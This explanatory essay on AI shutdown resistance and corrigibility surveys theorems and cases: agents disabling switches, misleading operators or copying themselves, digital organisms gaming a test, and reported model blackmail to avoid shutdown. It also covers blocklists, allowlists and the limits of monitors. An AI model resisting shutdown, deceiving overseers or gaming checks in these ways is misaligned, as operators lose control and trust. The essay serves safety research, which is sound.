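There are many ways around a shutdown switch because a shutdown takes several steps, and interfering with any one of them is enough to prevent it. Someone has to notice a reason for the shutdown, decide to act and reach the switch. The signal then has to arrive, and the system has to stop and stay stopped. Most of the methods Thornley lists can be sorted by the step they interfere with. An agent could hide behaviour that people would object to, so that nobody sees a reason to stop it. It could use misleading arguments to change their decision, have other agents block the button, or build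 a decoy button for them to press. It could also create versions of itself that don't respond to the button.

Where the system runs determines how many of these are open. A program that only plays chess has none of them, and an agent without network access can't copy itself to another server. Designers therefore have partial control over whether premise 3 holds. Persuasion is harder to remove, because a useful system generally produces something that people read.

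As for premise 4, people who know a subject well still leave gaps in their rules. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who use genetic algorithms and other forms of digital evolution. In one account, a search used physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms to look for low-energy arrangements, and it put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to prevent this, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists then gave up on the collaboration.

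In another account, the researcher Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some became tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Lehman and colleagues explain that experts often don't think to exclude a solution that seems ridiculous to them. A list of forbidden routes tends to omit the same kind of solution, since its author writes down what she can imagine somebody doing.

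### Whether a more capable system finds more

The ending of the story in the Arbital article bears on premise 5. After many penalties, the AI goes back to helping landladies with the garbage, and all seems well. It then becomes so capable that nobody can edit it against its will, and only afterward notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates. By then the programmers can no longer fill this last gap in the list. The article concludes that commercial pressure to fix visible problems in today's system will not produce systems that remain safe after large gains in capability.

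A story can't establish that a system would put effort into looking for new routes. Looking takes time that it could spend on its task, and one might hope that this cost would be enough to discourage it. Thornley addresses this hope with his Third Theorem. (His First Theorem, on which agents that prefer an unpressed button try to keep it unpressed, treats trying as free.)

The theorem is about patience, which is a willingness to accept less now for the sake of more later. Thornley's example is an agent whose goal is to discover facts and which acts in a series of time steps. The reasoning runs as follows:

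1. The agent is patient enough to prefer finding no facts now and 101 at the next step to finding 50 now and none at the next step, whatever happens afterwards.
2. "Whatever happens afterwards" includes being shut down. So it prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, 0, shutdown).
3. A step in which it finds nothing is worth nothing to it. So (50, 0, shutdown) is exactly as good as (50, shutdown).
4. It therefore prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, shutdown).

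The agent would give up 50 facts now to avoid being shut down at the next step, because it could then find 101. A more patient agent would give up more. Designers can't simply leave patience out, because an agent with none would take whatever it could get at each step and be of little use.

The general theorem has four assumptions besides patience. First, the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer. Second, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Third, given any two prospects, it either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. Fourth, it is indifferent between two courses of events that have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown, so a dislike of the means affects its preferences only if the utilities already reflect it. Under these assumptions, for every trade that the agent is patient enough to make, it will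 accept some loss either to prevent a later shutdown or to cause one, but the theorem doesn't determine which. In the example, the agent favours prevention because of step 3, where an idle step is worth exactly as much as being off.

Suppose the fact-finder can spend the whole first step looking for an unblocked way around the switch, and finds one with probability *p*. If it succeeds, it goes on to discover 101 facts. If it fails, someone shuts it down before it discovers any. An agent that maximizes the expected number of facts will search when 101*p* is greater than the 50 facts it would get by working instead, which means when *p* is above about 0.495. At *p* = 0.2 it expects about 20 facts from searching, so it gets on with its work. At *p* = 0.8 it expects about 81, so it searches. The theorem concerns outcomes that are certain, so the probabilities are an addition to it. The agent's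 goal and patience are the same in both cases, as are the patches, but searching is worth more to the second agent because it is better at finding a way around the switch.

The theorem is about preferences, so it can't show that an undiscovered route exists or that the agent would find it. Thornley concludes only that patient agents will often make significant sacrifices to find methods their trainers didn't anticipate. Greater capability could also help the designers. A more capable system may better understand what a rule was for, and designers can use capable systems to look for gaps before anyone else finds them. A better searcher very likely finds more routes, but the open question in premise 5 is whether it finds them faster than the designers do.

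### Two searches that survived a change of rules

Charles Ofria, a researcher at Michigan State University, worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. An organism that performs certain tasks gets to run its code faster, so it copies itself faster. According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with a high mutation rate, and to do this he had to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He set the system to pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent did, the system deleted it.

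Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved not to copy when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly outside it. He changed the test so that its inputs had the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but the rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only at random. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and the survivors then copied faster.

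Ofria's third attempt worked. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent and deleted, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. The earlier rules had relied on behaviour sampled elsewhere, whereas this one measured what he wanted to prevent, in the place where it mattered. It therefore covered every way of copying faster, including ways he had never thought of. He could use such a rule because a computer can record copying rates, but an operator has no comparable measure of how far a system has misled her.

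Eurisko, the program that helped Douglas Lenat design fleets for a naval wargame, got past a rule change meant to stop it. Lenat's *Nature of Heuristics III* describes the contest, in which each entrant had an imaginary trillion credits to spend on a fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about 50 parameters, each with roughly ten possible values, which makes something like 10<sup>50</sup> possible designs. The game's designers had concluded from their own mathematical model that the best fleet had about 20 enormous ships, and most entrants brought something similar. Eurisko's 1981 fleet won the tournament with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons.

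The fleet also included a tiny ship so agile that no ordinary enemy could hit it. If the battle went badly, Lenat could leave this ship alone at the front, withdraw the others for repairs and in effect start again. The organizers banned repairs for later tournaments and made other changes that ruled out most of the fleet's odd features. Eurisko then searched under the new rules and won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly very fast, unarmoured ships.

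The second fleet's design was nearly the opposite of the first's, but some general lessons about the game carried over, such as choosing designs that are almost but not quite extreme. The organizers had outlawed particular designs, but the method that produced them still worked. Lenat called the discoveries loopholes in the rulebook and did not claim they were insights into naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit still left enough crew.

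Each morning Lenat went through the results of Eurisko's overnight search, removed rules of thumb he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. Eurisko is therefore weak evidence about what a program does unaided, but it is better evidence about what rule-makers can miss. The game's rule-makers had studied it carefully and still missed the winning designs two years running.

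Both cases show that a search can get around a revised rule without hostility towards the people who wrote it. Ofria's organisms did so with no representation of him or his purpose. His test is also a fair analogue of an off switch, because organisms that failed it were deleted.

Neither case shows how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and picked 32 from 90 submissions, so a patch that worked at once was unlikely to appear. But their collection does include patches that succeeded. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving it, once "fixed" a sorting program by making it always return an empty list, which the tests scored as correctly sorted. When another test limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. The researchers kept revising the tests and banning particular tricks, and in every such case they eventually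 got properly repaired software.

Present AI systems also differ from both searches. Evolution tries enormous numbers of variants blindly, and Eurisko had, in Lenat's words, an "absence of common sense knowledge". A system trained on human writing has much of that knowledge and might use it to respect the purpose of a rule, or to find a way around it more quickly. We can't tell from the old cases which it would do. Failed patches were also easier to recover from in those cases. Ofria could delete his organisms whenever he liked, so he could fail twice and still try again, and the tournament organizers could rewrite the rules every year. An operator whose AI system has disabled its off switch may not get another attempt.

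### Where the weight falls

Premises 3 and 4 together require only one effective route that no patch covers. This condition is easy to meet for an agent with broad access to networks and people. Premise 5 affects when a failure happens and how far a good record can be trusted, but an agent that already knows an unpatched route doesn't need to become more capable to use it.

The argument depends mostly on premises 1 and 2. The historical cases don't show that these hold for present-day AI, because in those cases both were true by construction. Selection always favours organisms that copy faster, and Lenat set up Eurisko to win. For a present-day AI system, someone has to show that it searches widely and that its goals, taken together, still favour staying on. If both are true, the operator's safety depends on whether anyone can close the gaps in the list of forbidden routes. Otherwise, the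 system may leave its off switch alone even if the list has many gaps.

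## Whether a list of forbidden or permitted actions can be complete

A list can be complete if its author can go through every option and knows what each one does. Noughts and crosses, Arbital's example, is small enough for this. It has at most 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 362,880 possible games, so a computer can check them all in a moment. If programmers forbid an agent to play in the top left corner, it can play in any of the other three, which are just as good, but the programmers can find those by rotating the board and forbid them too.

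This works only for the ideal game, in which a player can only mark squares. "The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution", by Lehman and colleagues, describes a 1997 class competition at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by marking a square extremely far away. The opposing programs tried to extend their record of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. A complete analysis of five-in-a-row would not have covered the crash, because the opponents' memory is not part of the game.

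### Safe steps and safe plans

A blocklist forbids only the actions on it, while an allowlist permits only the actions on it. Making either list longer helps only to a limited extent, because lists usually name single actions and agents carry out plans made up of several actions.

If the record-copying agent has 20 permitted actions and its plans run for ten steps, it has 20<sup>10</sup> possible plans, or about 10 trillion. A person checking one plan a second would need about 325,000 years. A computer checking a million a second would need four months, or 130 years if the plans were two steps longer. Removing one action from the allowlist still leaves 19<sup>10</sup> plans, or about 6 trillion.

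The operator could check the 20 actions in an afternoon, but actions that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. Suppose two machines can send the stop command, and the allowlist lets the agent take a machine offline for maintenance. If the agent takes one offline, the operator can use the other, but if it takes both offline, she can't send the command, even though the agent has done nothing the allowlist forbids.

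She can prevent this with a single rule that at least one of the two machines must always be online. The rule covers every plan, of any length, that would take both down at once. A short rule can work when a very long list doesn't, as long as the rule describes a condition that someone can check.

### Rules about acts, mechanisms and effects

The operator could write a rule that forbids an act ("do not disable the stop program"), interference with a mechanism ("do not interfere with anything between my keyboard and your process"), or an effect ("do nothing that makes shutdown less likely or less effective").

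| Behaviour | Rule about the act | Rule about the mechanism | Rule about the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling the stop program | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Slowing the stop program down | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Running a copy on another server | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Sending misleading reports | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Working so well that nobody wants to stop it | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

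The broader rules cover more routes but are harder to apply. To enforce the rule about the act, the operator only has to search the logs for one event. For the rule about the mechanism, she has to know every part of the path her command takes. For the rule about the effect, she has to estimate what people would have done if the agent had behaved differently. That rule also forbids good work, which she didn't intend.

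The programmers in Arbital's story about heroin run into the same difficulty. They eventually extend their ban to anyone who gives people happiness-producing drugs against their will, and then have to adjust it so the AI doesn't try to shut down the better parts of psychiatric hospitals.

A rule against anything that makes shutdown less likely or less effective is complete in one sense, because it covers every route by definition, but it is hard to apply. Arbital compares the word "poisonous", which is simple for us to say but picks out a set of molecules that is extremely complicated to describe in chemical terms. A person who hears "nothing poisonous" can rely on a great deal of knowledge that isn't in the instruction. An agent told to do nothing that makes shutdown less likely needs similar background knowledge about people and their reasons for stopping machines.

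### Less likely than what?

Suppose the operator would stop an idle agent with probability 0.9, because it is wasting a server, and one that works competently with probability 0.4. The probability falls to 0.1 if the agent works exceptionally well, or if it works competently and sends misleading reports.

| Behaviour | Chance of shutdown | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with competent work |
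|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.9 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Competent work | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Excellent work | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Competent work, misleading reports | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

A rule against making shutdown less likely needs a baseline to compare the agent's behaviour with. If the baseline is doing nothing, the rule forbids the agent from doing its job. If the baseline is competent work, the rule allows competent work but forbids excellent work. Allowing small reductions in the probability of shutdown doesn't help, because excellent work and misleading reports reduce it by the same amount, whichever baseline we choose.

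*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Nayebi (2025), formalizes such a rule. It describes an assistant that ranks several safety scores above its task. One score depends on how much the assistant's move changes the probability that the switch works. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is that probability had the assistant done nothing at this step, and *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability after its move, the score is −|*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>|. An assistant that lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.70 loses 0.25. But because the formula counts only the size of the change, an assistant that repairs a faulty switch and raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.95 also loses 0.25. This discourages the assistant from accumulating more and more ways to be shut down, but also from making the repairs that Soares and colleagues hoped a corrigible agent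 would make.

Even "doing nothing" can be defined in different ways. The 2025 version uses a baseline world in which nothing changes, while Nayebi's 2026 workshop version uses a world that carries on without the assistant. Suppose the switch runs on a battery that is slowly running down. Under the 2025 baseline, the assistant is penalized if the battery dies but not if it recharges the battery. The 2026 baseline reverses this, so the assistant is penalized for recharging the battery but not for letting it die. Yet the later baseline is more reasonable in other ways, since it doesn't penalize the assistant for changes it didn't cause.

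Nayebi's definition of corrigibility over many steps avoids the problem with repairs by ruling out only losses of control. The assistant must never disable, hide or press the switch, and none of its actions may raise the expected loss of human control above what it would be if the assistant did nothing. The loss of control is a number from 0 to 1, and each action raises it by an amount that the designer chose for that action. So this rule about effects still depends on a list, because the designer has to assign a risk to each action.

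### Honest answers and scheduled shutdowns

Suppose the operator suspects that the agent is corrupting the database and plans to stop it unless it can explain the errors. She asks, and the agent truthfully replies that they come from a faulty scanner. She checks the scanner and lets the agent continue. The answer made shutdown less likely than silence would have, so a strict rule against actions with that effect would forbid it.

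Nayebi's assistant has a separate score for truthfulness, which rules out lies. For statements that are true but misleading, Nayebi relies on another score, which penalizes changes in a range of measures. One suggested measure concerns whether anyone will press the switch within a few steps, but it doesn't distinguish informing the operator from misleading her, whether we follow Nayebi's description or the formula. According to the description, the assistant loses points for any rise or fall in the probability of a press, so it loses points for the honest answer about the scanner. The formula, however, uses the highest probability that any behaviour by the people and the rest of the environment could produce. If the assistant talks the operator out of pressing the switch, she still could press it, so the measure stays the same and the assistant loses nothing, whether it informed her or misled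 her.

Any rule about effects must therefore also distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence. A test that counts influence as legitimate if it gives the operator a more accurate understanding of her decision would allow the honest answer and rule out the misleading reports, but it could still allow selective reporting. Suppose the agent knows ten relevant facts and tells her only the five that favour carrying on. Everything it says is true and she knows more than before, but she may be more likely to decide wrongly.

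We could instead ask whether she would object if she knew exactly how the agent had chosen its words. This handles selective reporting better, but someone has to work out what she would object to. An agent that is persuasive enough might also talk her out of objecting.

An agent can also defeat the purpose of a shutdown, without interfering with the switch, by hurrying to finish its work first. Suppose the operator schedules a shutdown for six o'clock and the agent finishes copying the records at five. The shutdown happens on time but interrupts nothing. If she only wanted the server free overnight, this is the best possible result. But if she had learned that the records were confidential and wanted to keep some of them from being copied, the shutdown came too late.

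The operator could require the agent to work exactly as it would have if nobody had scheduled a shutdown. This rule would let the agent finish at five if it would have done so anyway, but not speed up because of the shutdown. But it would also forbid the agent to save its files and leave things in good order before six, which most operators would want it to do. Whether preparing for a shutdown is acceptable depends on why the operator wants the agent to stop, and she may not have told it.

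### What an allowlist gains and costs

Arbital recommends confining an AI to "conservative categories" of strategies that people have actively approved, rather than letting it choose from a constantly expanding space of possible strategies minus the ones on a blocklist. If an agent becomes able to do something that nobody had thought of, a blocklist permits it by default, while an allowlist forbids it. An allowlist therefore doesn't need updating just because the agent has become more capable, at least as long as its entries are narrow.

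Computer security has a similar principle, called fail-safe defaults. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) advise designers to base access on permission rather than exclusion. One reason is that omissions from an allowlist are safer and easier to notice. If the operator leaves out a harmless action, the agent gets stuck and she soon hears about it, whereas an agent can take a harmful action missing from a blocklist and she may never find out.

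The principle can apply to the switch as well as to the agent's actions. OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026) describes a central system that stops research models' output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the system itself goes down.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. For an AI agent, this means checking every action just before it happens, using a mechanism that the agent can't alter or skip. Checking only at the start of the task is not enough, because the plan can change. The mechanism also has to keep a record of what has already happened. In the example of the two machines, it can block the agent from taking down one machine only if it has a record that the other is offline.

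These principles were designed to control who can read or change stored information. They help less when a single permission covers a huge variety of behaviour. "Send messages to the operator" is one entry on an allowlist, but with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words there are 10<sup>60</sup> possible strings of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but the rest include both honest and misleading reports. If the operator limits the agent to three fixed messages, such as "finished", "error" and "help needed", she can check them all, but the agent can no longer explain what went wrong.

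A list of permitted actions makes an AI less useful the more often its job requires something unlisted. Suppose one record in 50 is damaged and needs a tool that isn't on the list, and the operator takes two minutes to consider each request to use one. For 10,000 records, that comes to 200 requests and nearly seven hours of her time. If one record in five is damaged, it comes to 2,000 requests and about 67 hours. She will then be tempted to approve requests without reading them, or to add an entry like "use any repair tool", which may permit thousands of actions she has never considered.

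Someone also has to judge each new entry. Saltzer and Schroeder define a "prescript" as a rule that people must follow before they gain access to something, so that somebody has a chance to consider whether they need it. Requiring the operator to approve each new tool could serve this purpose. But if the agent proposes the tool and is her only source of information about what it does, she can't judge it reliably unless the agent describes it accurately. Arbital's article says that an AI that kept checking new strategies with its users might avoid disaster if it didn't deceive them or hide its faults, but advises against relying on this.

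A second person or a separate AI system could examine the proposals, which would make the operator less dependent on the agent. The reviewer would still have to understand each proposed tool and consider how it combines with everything already on the list. A new entry forms a pair with every existing one, so adding a tool to a list of 1,000 creates 1,000 new pairs to consider. The agent must also not have permission to edit the allowlist, since it could then grant itself every other permission.

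### The limits of checking an agent in advance

Instead of trying to complete a list, the operator might examine the agent to determine whether it will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves that no procedure can do this for every possible agent. The proof concerns agents that an attacker may have modified in any way, so the original safety scores may no longer be in place. It uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program.

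Nayebi's argument has four steps:

1. Suppose there were a checker that could take any agent and any environment and always report correctly whether the agent might ever violate corrigibility.
2. Take any program *P*, and build an agent that runs *P* and otherwise does nothing. If *P* finishes, the agent takes one forbidden action.
3. This agent violates corrigibility if *P* finishes, and never does if *P* runs forever.
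4. The checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. So the checker cannot exist.

Even a perfect definition of misbehaviour would not make a universal checker possible, because the forbidden action in step 2 can be as obvious as we like, such as disabling the stop program. Nayebi extends the result to checkers that can use oversight methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

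The theorem is about predicting a violation, and preventing one can be easier. If a mechanism outside the agent blocks every attempt to disable the stop program, the agent built from *P* can't disable it, and nobody has to predict whether *P* will finish. This works for actions the mechanism can recognize as they happen. It is much less useful against a misleading report, which may look like any other report.

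The theorem rules out only a single method that works for *all* agents, so it may still be possible to verify a particular one. Programmers regularly prove that particular programs finish, although no procedure can settle the question for every program. Similarly, an agent that can only print "finished" and stop is easy to verify. Designers can also make an agent verifiable, for example by giving it few enough internal states that someone can check them all.

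Some individual agents will still be very hard to verify. Suppose an agent tests the even numbers above 2 in order and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. To show that this agent is safe, we would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which says there is no such number. The finite memory of real computers doesn't help much in practice because there are too many possible states to check. A system with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> states, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

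Nayebi sees three ways to proceed: restrict agents to a kind that people can verify, accept guarantees that hold only with some probability, or rely on incentives, detection and response. In the 2025 version, Nayebi calls the first unlikely in practice and takes the other two. Nayebi also limits the question there to whether the agent will violate corrigibility within a fixed number of steps, *H*, with the length of current safety tests in mind. Those tests run to thousands of tokens (words or parts of words).

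Checking is feasible if it covers only a limited period. The checker simulates *H* steps many times and scores each run 1 if it contains a violation and 0 otherwise. It adds random noise to the results to protect private data, takes the average, and passes the agent if the average is below 1/4. This takes far less work than examining 10 trillion plans, because the checker examines only what this agent does in the simulation.

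Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation within *H* steps, but the test is more lenient. An agent that violates corrigibility in one run out of 20 would average about 0.05, so with enough runs it would almost certainly pass. A stricter tester could drop the noise and fail any agent after a single violation. To be 95 per cent confident that the true violation rate was below 1 in 1,000, that tester would need about 3,000 runs without a violation. Either way, the result applies only to the first *H* steps in the simulated environment.

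### Removing an option instead of forbidding it

In the earlier worked examples, a ban removed an option from the agent's choices. Such a ban works only if the designer describes the option and the agent's decision procedure applies the description correctly. Designers can instead remove the means of carrying out the option. If the server has no network connection, the agent can't run a copy of itself elsewhere, whatever its goal is and however it interprets its rules. Removing the connection also blocks every other strategy that needs a network, including strategies nobody has thought of. A blocklist can do this only if its author finds a description that covers them all.

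Removing network access also rules out all the useful work that needs a network. The designers also have to check that they have really removed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that some of the company's models had internet access during tests that were supposed to have none, because someone had configured the environment wrongly. A mistake like this can be worse than a known gap, because people are unlikely to write rules or set up monitoring for something they believe is impossible.

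Saltzer and Schroeder observed long ago that even systems built with security as an important aim had flaws that allowed ways around the intended restrictions, and that nobody then had a complete method for keeping such flaws out of large general-purpose systems. Designers who remove an option therefore still have to test whether it is gone, and may want a rule against it in case it isn't.

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary also defines "complete isolation", in which no information or control can pass between compartments. An agent in complete isolation could not affect anyone, but it couldn't deliver its work or receive a stop command either, so a useful agent needs some contact with its users.

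Removing options can still make a list much easier to check. If the designers remove 12 of the record-copying agent's 20 actions, 8<sup>10</sup> ten-step plans remain, about a billion. The computer that needed four months for the original set could check these in 18 minutes. But this count is valid only if each action is a single option with known effects. If one of the remaining eight actions is writing freely to the operator, the agent again has more options than anyone can check, and it cannot learn from any list which true statements would mislead her.

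## Whether a system can learn the general rule from listed cases

A list too short to serve as a complete set of rules may still be useful as a set of examples. If an AI system could work out what the examples have in common, it might also avoid ways around the switch that the operator never thought of. She would then need only enough cases to convey the idea, which is much easier than listing every case.

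### From many patches to one rule

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Armstrong describes a cleaning robot that needs a separate rule for each colour of vase. He suggests that the robot should work out what behaviour its makers wanted to prevent with these rules, and stop breaking vases altogether. Even the rule about white vases takes some learning, because the robot has to recognize a white vase in any room or light.

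In Armstrong's harder example, the robot has rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people. These acts don't look alike, so the robot would have to understand roughly what people care about to infer that it must not imprison small children. Armstrong left open whether any collection of patches would be rich enough to teach this, and whether the robot might instead learn to manipulate the people who write them.

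One reader was hopeful that a neural network would learn the general rule. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors, and it tends to find a fairly simple rule that fits the data. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a rule that lists colours, so the reader expected the network to learn the general rule first. In reply, someone agreed about vases but pointed out that the simplest rule can also be the wrong one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get people to press the button" may be simpler than any description of what they meant to reward.

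Another reader found the example artificial. A child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break everything else in the shop. This reader thought that anyone patching an AI of human ability could rely on the same sort of understanding.

Thornley is less optimistic about off switches. He sees no simple formula for deciding whether an action manipulates a shutdown button, so the general rule may be more complicated than a list of the methods that trainers have penalized. An agent that learns the simplest rule consistent with its training might then learn the list instead. The disagreement is partly about what the learner already knows, because "manipulation" is complicated to define from scratch but may be simple for a system that has already learned the concept from human writing.

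### Why more of the same cases don't help

Suppose training has stopped the record-copying agent from disabling the stop program, locking the operator's account or running a copy of itself. As Thornley warned, it may have learned a specific rule against those three acts instead of a general rule against undermining the operator's control. An agent following either rule would avoid all three acts.

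Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes the difficulty precise:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence under the general rule ÷ chance of the evidence under the specific rule).

If the general rule and the specific one predict good behaviour equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and seeing good behaviour doesn't change the odds between them. Someone who first thought the general rule a third as likely as the specific one should still think so after seeing the system behave well in a thousand more runs on the same three routes.

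Testing an agent on a route the trainers left out is much more informative. Suppose an agent with the general rule would pass up a chance to send misleading reports 95 per cent of the time, and an agent with the specific rule would do so 40 per cent of the time. If the tested agent passes up the chance, the odds in favour of the general rule rise from 0.33 to about 0.79. If it also passes up two further untrained routes with the same percentages, and the results are independent, the odds rise to about 4.5.

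The operator has a reason not to train against every way of resisting shutdown that she knows of, because good behaviour on the methods she has trained against shows little about how the agent will behave on others. If she has trained only an aversion to specific methods, the agent may still find it worthwhile to look for a new one, as Thornley's Third Theorem suggests.

Language models can learn different rules from identical cases. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in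 art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Both rules fit the cheese conversations, so the difference came from the earlier documents.

### A model in which training settles nothing new

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) study an extreme version of the problem. In their mathematical model, an agent's goal assigns a reward of zero or more to every state of its world. The agent visits only some of these states during training. A goal is "training-compatible" if the agent's behaviour in training was optimal for that goal. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one of the training-compatible goals at random.

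Rewards for unvisited states don't affect training, so we can shuffle them and the goal will still be training-compatible. Suppose the agent then faces an unfamiliar situation where it can either shut down or carry on. Being off is a final state, so the agent collects the reward for it only once. If the agent carries on, it may reach a state that it can return to repeatedly, collecting the reward each time.

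For example, suppose there is one such state, the agent can stay in it forever, and each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the same reward one step earlier. Staying there is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times the state's reward.

| Reward for being off | Reward for the other state | Value of shutting down | Value of carrying on | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 10 | Shut down |
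| 1 | 12 | 1 | 120 | Carry on |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 30 | Carry on |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 50 | Carry on |

Swapping the rewards in the top row turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours carrying on. This works for every goal that favours shutdown, but a goal that favours carrying on may still do so after the swap, as the bottom two rows show. So at least half of the goals favour carrying on. If the agent can reach *n* states of this kind, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* such counterparts, and the share that favours carrying on is at least *n*/(*n* + 1), or 90 per cent with nine states.

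The true share can be much higher. In the example with one state, the agent will shut down only if the reward for being off is more than ten times the reward for the other state. If we drew both rewards at random between 0 and 1, the agent would shut down only 5 per cent of the time.

In this model, no number of patches helps in new situations, because patches affect the agent's choices only in states it visits during training, and what it learns about one state doesn't carry over to others. Krakovna and Kramar call their assumptions simplifying and would like others to test them. Besides the random choice of goal, they assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that it gives enough weight to later rewards, and that it can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

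Thorstad objects to the model's assumption that an agent chooses randomly in unfamiliar situations. Someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake has probably never been in that situation before, but knows not to steal the snake because they know what theft is. If the model described people correctly, that person would be at least as likely to take the snake as to walk away. Thorstad says that leading AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as whether an act is theft, and apply them to new cases very reliably. An agent that has learned to honour requests to stop in familiar situations may therefore honour them in unfamiliar ones.

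This is a good objection to assuming that all training-compatible goals are equally likely, but a system can generalize well and still learn the wrong rule. Krakovna and Kramar themselves give the example of an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned a general rule that worked on new levels, but the rule was to reach the end, not the coin. Similarly, an agent that trainers penalize for tampering with the stop program might learn to leave system files alone, which would not stop it from misleading the operator.

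Thorstad concedes that generalization isn't perfect and that training may need to include more shutdown requests. His argument is most convincing for concepts that are common in human writing, such as theft. Stories about machines that accept being switched off are rarer, so experiments are needed to find out how well language models have learned that idea.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

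In 2025 Anthropic reported that language models from several companies, including its own Claude, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the company's attempts to train this behaviour out of Claude. They tested versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Without extra training, the model misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs on average.

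The researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios like the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. They then had the model write its responses under additional instructions, such as to be open about its reasoning and weigh its ethical obligations, and removed those instructions from the transcripts before training. The new transcripts showed the same good behaviour but explained it more often.

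| Training data | Approximate size, in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice in the last row was quite unlike the tests. A user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight asks for help, and the assistant discusses what to do. The assistant has no tools and faces no temptation itself. Yet training on this advice worked as well as training on the largest set of near-copies of the tests, with about 1/28 as much text.

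The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the explanations in the answers, and the subject of the advice alone was not enough to produce it. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should think and behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this revision, the rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training.

These results support Thornley's worry about examples of good behaviour, since thousands of example refusals had only a small effect on behaviour, even under very similar temptations. They also give some support to Thorstad, because a model that had learned to reason about other people's dilemmas applied that reasoning to its own.

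Held-out tests, which are unlike anything in the training data, are better evidence of whether a model has learned a general rule. Training on scenarios like the honeypots didn't reduce misaligned behaviour on a broader automated audit, while the model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training close to a test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

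Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the tests. The model's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models also differ in other ways, so the difference in training may not explain the whole gap.

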